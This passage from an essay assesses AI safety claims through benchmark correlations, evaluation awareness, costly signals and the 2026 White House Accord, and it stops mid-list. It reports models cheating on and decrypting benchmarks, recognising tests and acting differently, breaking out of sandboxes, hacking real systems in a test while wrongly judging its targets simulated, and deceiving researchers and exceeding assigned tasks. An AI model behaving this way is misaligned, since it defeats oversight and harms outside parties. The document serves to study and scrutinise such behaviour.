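For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. On the benchmarks with strongly negative correlations, more capable models did worse because they flattered users more and knew more about weapons. A developer could have trained and released a bigger model that was more useful to a terrorist, and announced its better ETHICS score as progress on safety.

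One case involved BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Others supply the information and serve as a comparison. Scores on the second kind correlated with capability at 0.77, because those questions mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting these scores as a safety metric.

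The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time gets 0.24, while one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second seems better calibrated because it is more accurate. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that removes the effect of accuracy.

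### How to read a high correlation

A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark useless. A chatbot that believes fewer medical myths will harm fewer patients, even if it improved only because its developer trained a bigger model. But the developer can't present that improvement as the result of special effort on safety. Researchers can also use the benchmark to test a safety technique by comparing one model's scores before and after applying it, because the model's general capability then changes much less. Ren and colleagues accepted this in principle, but they had seen researchers abandon such careful comparisons once a benchmark became popular.

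The correlation also reflects only the order of the models, not how safe any of them is, so all five models in the example could be safe enough to release, or none of them could be.

The correlation may also be high because rich developers both build the most capable models and spend the most on safety training. That could happen even if the benchmark measured real safety work. But Ren and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.70 for TruthfulQA in base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, so safety training can't explain most of it.

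Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is good. One that handed out random scores would have a correlation near zero.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues advised rechecking the benchmarks as training methods change. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, the test of lying that xAI later used in its framework. Researchers using MASK first find out what a model believes, then pressure it to say something else, so a model loses marks for lying but not for ignorance. On this test, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

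Another problem is that newer models sometimes get good scores by cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to find obscure facts on the web. In some cases it worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Cheating on a test for a dangerous skill makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, but cheating on a test of good behaviour could make a model look safer than it is.

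### When a model suspects a test

Pre-release tests are supposed to predict what a model will do once people are using it. The prediction can fail if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. In 2015, regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes how a model might hide an ability, or pretend to share its developer's goals, so that the developer releases it or leaves it unchanged.

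Models notice tests much more often than they used to. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's earlier models mentioned being tested in 1–3% of behavioural audits, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10–15%. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, it found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned the testing so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments (Anthropic's report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

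AISI published its latest findings on 2 December 2026. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often it behaved differently because of that belief.

AISI was mainly studying whether a monitor can catch a model that misbehaves. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks harmful steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Monitoring is an important backup when a model recognises that it is being tested. If models get better at recognising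 tests while monitors get worse at catching misbehaviour, both the tests and their backup become less reliable.

Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem in November, when it released Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model was less inclined to break out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it. But it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

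The improvement could come from better training, from the model recognising the sandbox as a test, or from both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed about these explanations in October, when they compared Mythos 5 with newer models.

### How much the suspicion matters

A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic's report on the model for giving little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changed the model's choices. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity during audits and judged that this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Without a better estimate of how those choices changed, readers couldn't tell whether to adjust the safety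 results up or down, or by how much.

Two recent experiments had different results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, in a scenario that tempts a model to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added sentence told it that this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls the result very tentative. Such measurements are expensive, so the author tried only the one change to the prompt that had seemed most informative in earlier work.

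In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test changed the results little, but telling it what the test was for changed them a lot, and a wrong explanation shifted them in the opposite direction from a right one. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real work.

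OpenAI benefits from the conclusion that its models behave better in real use than in tests, though that isn't a reason to think it false. The two studies used different models and scenarios, so both could be right. Together they suggest that no standard correction exists and that a developer has to measure the effect for each new model.

A better test would be one that models can't recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. None of the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help. This is much better evidence than good behaviour in an obvious test. But the study covers a limited set of scenarios, and other models may be able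 to recognise them as tests. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings, partly because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

### What a test can still show

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, as long as the model didn't cheat, but showing that a model can't is much harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but too few were hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate long research projects, relying partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In September, METR judged that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it was still uncertain. METR disclosed that Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary before it came out in November.

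Bad behaviour in a test is also informative, even if the model thought nobody real was involved. In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the setting is simulated.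 The rate of nine in 43 isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, where the safeguards would be on.

A clean test result is limited evidence of safety because the worst failures may be rare. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 1%, so a model that performs a million tasks a day could fail 10,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell the test runs from real use.

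### If nobody agrees on what makes AI safe

Some people object that nobody can identify safetywashing in AI, because nobody knows which approach to safety is right. Experts disagree about whether the main danger from AI is biased decisions, terrorism or machines that escape control, and about what would prevent each. People may then use "safetywashing" as an insult for any company that prefers a different theory.

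The objection is partly right. A company that works to make its chatbot less sexist is making it safer in an ordinary sense, and a critic who cares only about extinction would be wrong to call that fake. Ren and colleagues also rely on a disputed definition, since they count something as safety progress only if it is separate from capability progress. A doctor who wants fewer wrong answers from a chatbot may reasonably not care whether the improvement comes from greater capability.

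An outsider can test a particular claim without a complete theory of safety. If a company says that its new filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents, people who disagree about other safety questions can still agree on how to check. A company misleads people if it presents its work on reducing sexist answers as a response to their fear of extinction, whichever danger is greater. When the evidence doesn't settle whether a measure works, critics should call it "unproven" rather than "safetywashing", which is a much stronger charge.

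Claims about AI safety differ a lot in how far anyone can check them now:

| Claim | Can anyone check it now? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Our new safeguards are harder to get round | Yes | The same experts break them as quickly as the old ones |
| Our model is more honest than its capability alone would predict | Yes | It scores no better than other equally capable models |
| Our monitor catches most rule-breaking | Partly, by planting violations | Testers often get past it |
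| Our model behaves as well in real use as in tests | Partly, with the company's records | Failures are more common in real use |
| Our model would never resist human control | No | One real attempt would disprove it, but no number of clean tests could prove it |
| Our work has made human extinction less likely | No | Nobody has an agreed way to measure this |

A company may have good reasons to believe the last two claims, and they may be true. But it should present them as opinions, and a customer or lawmaker shouldn't accept a test score as proof of them.

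### What a company should publish

A company that wants outsiders to believe a measure works should make it possible to prove the company wrong. For a monitor that is supposed to stop AI agents from leaving their sandbox, it could publish:

- the harm the monitor is meant to prevent, and the chain of steps from one to the other;
- a prediction made before the test, such as that the monitor will catch at least 95% of the escapes that an outside team attempts;
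- results for the same agents without the monitor, so that readers can see what difference it made;
- the number of attempts and every failure, with dangerous details removed;
- how often the agents seemed to recognise the test, and how their behaviour changed when they did;
- the result that would make the company stop relying on the monitor.

If the outside team makes 200 attempts and the monitor catches 170, the catch rate is 85% and the prediction was wrong. The company can still argue that 85% is worth having, but it can't keep claiming 95%.

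Companies sometimes revise a safety claim when the evidence changes, as they should. In the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and unless a company gives a range, outsiders can't tell how many more incidents it would take to prove the new rating wrong.

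## Fourth check: whether the measure cost its maker anything

When outsiders can't work out how much a measure lowers a risk, they can still ask what the company gave up to adopt it. The answer can help them guess how the company behaves where they can't watch.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who can't tell beforehand which applicants will be good at a job. If able people find it easier to earn a degree, they may get one while others decide it isn't worth the effort. Employers can then use the degree to judge ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. A degree that was equally hard for everyone wouldn't help employers tell the two groups apart, however hard it was.

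### A careful developer and a careless one

Suppose a developer gains 10 if people believe it is careful. It could let an outside body test every model and withhold any that fail. This costs a careful developer 4, because few of its models fail, but it costs a careless developer 15, because many of its models fail. Or it could issue a press release about safety, which costs either developer 1.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer | What outsiders learn |
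|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing, when a careful reputation is worth 10** | Gains 6, so adopts it | Would lose 5, so declines | Which developer is careful |
| **Press release, when it is worth 10** | Gains 9, so issues it | Gains 9, so issues it | Nothing |
| **Testing, when it is worth 20** | Gains 16, so adopts it | Gains 5, so adopts it | Nothing |

The testing is a costly signal only while a careful reputation is worth between 4 and 15. Public alarm can push the reputation's value above that range, because frightened customers, staff and lawmakers care more about which companies are careful, and a company that seems careful may also help prevent a law. In the last row, the careless developer has adopted the testing too. If it really withholds the models that fail, people are safer than before the alarm, but they can no longer tell the two developers apart.

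That row assumes that outsiders keep trusting everyone who adopts the testing. If they notice that careless developers have joined in, the reputation it brings becomes less valuable and some careless developers drop out, so alarm weakens the signal without destroying it. With equal numbers of careful and careless developers, the model settles when about a third of the careless ones adopt the testing. An outsider can then be 75% sure that a developer who adopts it is careful. This makes the testing worth 15 to a careless developer (75% of 20), exactly what it costs.

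A careful developer can also restore the signal by doing more. If costs rise in proportion, making the testing slightly more than a third stricter costs a careless developer just over 20, which is too much, but costs a careful one only about 5.3. When the public is afraid, outsiders should therefore expect more from a company before they are impressed, and compare its measures with what its competitors are doing at the time. They should also rely more on the third check, because a measure that every company adopts can still lower the risk.

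### Three models that companies held back

Withholding a finished model looks like an expensive signal, because the developer has already paid to build it. There are three well-known examples:

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | OpenAI, February 2019 | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| **What the developer gave up** | Publishing the full model | Selling its best model to everyone | An October launch |
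| **For how long** | Nearly nine months | Nine weeks, until it released a model of the same class with more safeguards | Until it released a successor in mid-November |
| **Stated reason** | People could mass-produce deceptive text | The model was too good at hacking | The model fell short in safety tests |
| **Rival explanations** | Publicity | Too little computing power, or publicity before a share sale | The faults made it a bad product, or OpenAI wanted to look careful |

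GPT-2 continued any text that a user gave it. OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones in stages, and released the full model in November 2019 after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI almost no revenue, since it had no products to sell. It lost some goodwill among researchers, including Anima Anandkumar, who accused it of hype and of spreading fear, but the delay also brought far more press coverage than a research paper normally gets. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had made using about $50,000 of computing, so OpenAI was withholding very little for the last few months.

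Anthropic had more to lose by withholding Mythos Preview. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic explained that it would not release the model generally, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, selected partners would use it to find and repair such flaws. Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. That makes the decision a better signal, because following a rule that binds every company doesn't show which of them are careful.

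On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which passes most risky requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An Anthropic executive told Beatrice Nolan that the company was releasing it then because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share listing just over a week earlier.

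The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a rival theory that Mythos was so expensive to run that Anthropic couldn't offer it to everyone until it had signed new computing deals. If so, most of the sales Anthropic gave up were ones it couldn't have made anyway. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* accepts that a shortage might have played a part but concludes that safety concerns were decisive. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic later admitted to investors that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need.

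A shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity work. A company that was only short of computers could have charged more or rationed each customer's use, and let customers use the model for anything. Both explanations are probably partly right, which would make the sacrifice real but smaller than it looked.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises reports that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers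 already had new models to use. By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI probably gave up a few weeks of extra sales from an improved model.

OpenAI probably didn't hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its abilities were weak. Gangwar wrote that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But a model that works alone and goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product. A bank that used it on customer accounts would soon complain, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if the company didn't care about catastrophe.

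The timing also weakens the signal, because looking careful was more useful than usual when alarm about AI was high and the White House was about to sign an accord with AI companies. Gangwar credited the story to the Wall Street Journal, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credited the New York Times. Outsiders can't tell whether somebody leaked the story or OpenAI wanted it known.

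### When a warning doubles as an advertisement

In the essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. Someone who warns that a social media company can control people's minds, for example, repeats what the company would like its advertisers to believe. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists.

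Critics of AI companies think the companies now do this for themselves. A model too dangerous to release must be very powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. A comment under Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* describes a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release". That dates the routine to GPT-2, which several of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei, had worked on. TPI Media Group noted that awe at Mythos was good for Anthropic's business and would make the company more attractive if it sold shares.

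The charge has some merit, but a warning can be both good advertising and true. Outsiders could check part of the warning about Mythos because it concerned flaws in other people's software. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The software developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

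The business newsletter Stratechery, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, also considered the cautious roll-out justified, but added that people had apparently got round Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the release. That supports Anthropic's warning about the danger but casts doubt on its reason for ending the delay.

Another reply is that Anthropic's reputation for caution has hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company told investors its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation. It had already lost business by restricting how its technology could be used. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.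 The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

That refusal is a much stronger signal than a warning, because a company that didn't care could have kept the government's business by agreeing. Anthropic may have won some admirers by refusing, but it's hard to believe it expected to profit. The signal is mostly about surveillance and weapons, though, and a company could hold firm on those and still be careless about losing control of its models.

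Another useful check is whether a warning would make customers want the product more. Warning that a model is brilliant at hacking makes it sound impressive, as did OpenAI's fear in 2019 that GPT-2 wrote too convincingly. A warning that a model deceived its developers and ignored instructions has no such appeal. On this point, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing of the three decisions, despite its timing.

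### What the companies told investors

Sam Altman said on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A listing might have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion, so waiting sounds like a huge sacrifice.

But Ma also mentioned a New York Times report from June that OpenAI was already leaning towards listing in 2027. A major consideration then was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its listing and quickly tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September. Altman probably gave a new reason for a delay that was likely anyway, in which case the safety concern cost OpenAI little. He also didn't name any safety condition that OpenAI would have to meet before listing. He did argue that the company must be able to make decisions that don't obviously benefit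 its shareholders. Staying private may make such decisions easier, but it doesn't ensure that OpenAI will make them.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing. On 29 September the Financial Times reported on its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, before Anthropic had made it public. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns of 'existential' AI risks in IPO filing* (2026), the prospectus included a warning of "existential risks to humanity". Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. By Mills's count, its risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

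The State of AI, a little-known website, argued that this warning meant more than Anthropic's earlier ones. It said that talking about extinction had carried little risk and helped the brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Liability does give Anthropic's lawyers a reason to check every sentence. But investors are much more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it included, so including the warning is the safer choice for a company whether or not it is careful.

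Long lists of risks are also common in such filings, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Despite the warning, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and on 19 November its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Nobody can know whether investors would have paid even more without the warning.

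Anthropic's more specific admissions are stronger evidence because a competitor could use either one against the company. Mills reported that Anthropic disclosed how four of its models had entered real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. It also told investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. If he is right, Anthropic sounded more willing in its essays to make sacrifices than it did in the S-1, for which it is legally liable.

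Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic may soon face that test, because news of its pause on releasing advanced models came eleven days after its shares began trading. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so a pause that cut sales by 5% would cost about $65 million a week. He expects the founders to keep control, so ordinary shareholders would struggle to overrule them. But a falling share price would also hurt the founders and any staff who own shares. As of early December, the pause is too recent to have cost much.

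### When cost is misleading

Some useful measures require almost no sacrifice. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's own systems. That was a trivial sacrifice, but the check could have prevented serious harm. In AISI's test of Mythos 5 in July, cutting off internet access would have required very little sacrifice and kept the model away from real people and organisations. Anyone who judged measures only by how much their makers gave up would dismiss both precautions.

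Expensive measures can also be useless. Chemical firms in Responsible Care had to pay for outside certification, yet Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents. A developer that delays a model loses sales, but the delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to fix the model or prepare for it, and no competitor releases a similar one first. Withholding a model from the public also does not remove the risks of using it inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it had found problems in its safety processes after its staff began using Mythos Preview.

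A large sum may also be a small sacrifice for a rich company. DataNorth reported that Anthropic promised its Mythos partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits cost Anthropic only what it spends running the model, and even their full value is less than 0.1% of the $141 billion it has raised, by Mowshowitz's count. An outsider who looked only at who had paid could even trust the wrong company, because a careless rich company might easily pay 15 while a careful start-up might not have 4 to spend.

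## The four checks applied to the White House Accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to judge than one company's promise because six companies signed the same short text and may act on it very differently. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Several of these companies had recently admitted that their models had hacked outside systems. On the day of the signing, a Republican senator blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews.

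### What the companies signed

The Accord runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in ways nobody intended.
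2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord's closing paragraph says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day. For now, there is no penalty for breaking the Accord, and nobody enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

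Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have been the accord's main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Two of Politico's sources said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape the text. The companies therefore largely wrote their own promise, and although they may know best where their controls fail, they also knew which duties they would rather avoid.

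The executives were open about wanting to reassure people. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month had found that 73% of respondents worried AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

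Trump also stood to gain, because opposition to data centres was a problem for Republicans five weeks before the midterms. He used the occasion to predict that data centres would become "very popular". Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. These motives help explain why everyone wanted an accord that autumn, but they don't show whether it will make anyone safer.

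### Praise, faint praise and criticism

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was the most enthusiastic. He called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference on the post-war economy, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The comparison is generous, because the Accord set up no institution, while Bretton Woods led to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which had staff, money and rules.

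The signatories were less enthusiastic. Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", and Amodei told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The text provides for independent auditors, so Musk was either joking or expected the auditors to have little independence.

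Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harms. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more sympathetic and thought the Accord tried to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on safety.

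In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and pointed out that an audit doesn't stop an incident. But he also said that companies can't simply ignore a voluntary code, especially while calls for regulation are growing. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for stricter measures, with mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States did not join them. On social media, much of the discussion was about a typo under Trump's signature, "Unites States".

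### What has happened since

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would head it. Two other officials, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, are vice chairs alongside Ferguson.

In its first action, the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The officials warned that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but they had no new rules to back up the warning.

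Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the Accord, and that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws at the meeting.

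The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

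The most recent account, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 6 December 2026), confirms that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no set date for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the task force will now communicate with the companies through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Faisal writes for a small technology site, so this detail needs confirmation.

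### What the promise obliges the companies to do

The Accord does well on "What will the company do?", the first of the six questions for reading a promise. Outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor or a board committee, which they can't do with a promise to take safety seriously.

The trigger is weaker. The duties apply whenever a company trains or deploys a frontier model, but no test result requires it to stop training or withhold a model. The company has to fix the problems that its controls, team and auditor identify, so looking less carefully reduces what it is required to fix.

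The December timetable answers the question of when, but its wording varies between sources. Faisal applies "will aim" to the whole list, while in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the phrase applies only to the board meeting. The statement also uses the word "external" for the auditor, where the Accord uses "independent". A company could hire a consultancy that already depends on it for business, announce this on December 31 and claim to have met the deadline. Critics could reply that it had broken the Accord, but they would have to argue about what "independent" means.

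Wheeler's criticism applies most clearly to the question of who decides. The minimum standards due in January are "internal", so each company can apparently choose how strict to make them. Faisal also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

The Accord has no penalty for breaking it, but a company that did so could still face legal action. Ferguson's agency can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might give it a case. Nothing so far suggests that the agency plans to use this power. California offers a firmer means of enforcement because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A company that copied its Accord duties into its framework would risk a fine if it ignored them. Outsiders can easily check whether any of the six companies has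 done this, and it would be a good sign because no one has asked them to.

The last question is who may change the text. No account of the Accord mentions a procedure for amending or leaving it, so a signatory can probably leave whenever it likes if it accepts some bad publicity.

### Whether the companies have carried it out

As of 6 December, no deadline has passed, so it is too early to fault any company for breaking the Accord or to credit any for keeping it.

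While they wait, outsiders can record what each company was already doing on 29 September. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. For example, OpenAI's board had a safety committee, and Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review of its compliance about once a year. If OpenAI reports in January that a board committee has met, the Accord may have changed nothing. The same report from a company that had no such committee would be stronger evidence that the Accord had an effect.

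Meeting the December deadline will also prove less than the headlines suggest, because a company can hire an auditor in a few weeks but a serious audit takes much longer. On 1 January, outsiders will at most be able to learn whether a contract exists and what it allows. The terms to look for are the auditor's access, payment, freedom to publish and power to report failure.

If Faisal is right about the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders should also watch who reports on compliance. A joint statement that "the signatories" have met their commitments could hide one company that hasn't, much as Responsible Care may have hidden the dirtier chemical firms. Separate statements from each of the six companies would be better evidence, even if some were embarrassing.

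### Whether it would lower the risk

The Accord's clearest target is a model that gets into computer systems it shouldn't enter. For the four layers to prevent a serious incident of this kind, five things have to go right:

1. The internal controls notice early signs that the model is doing this.
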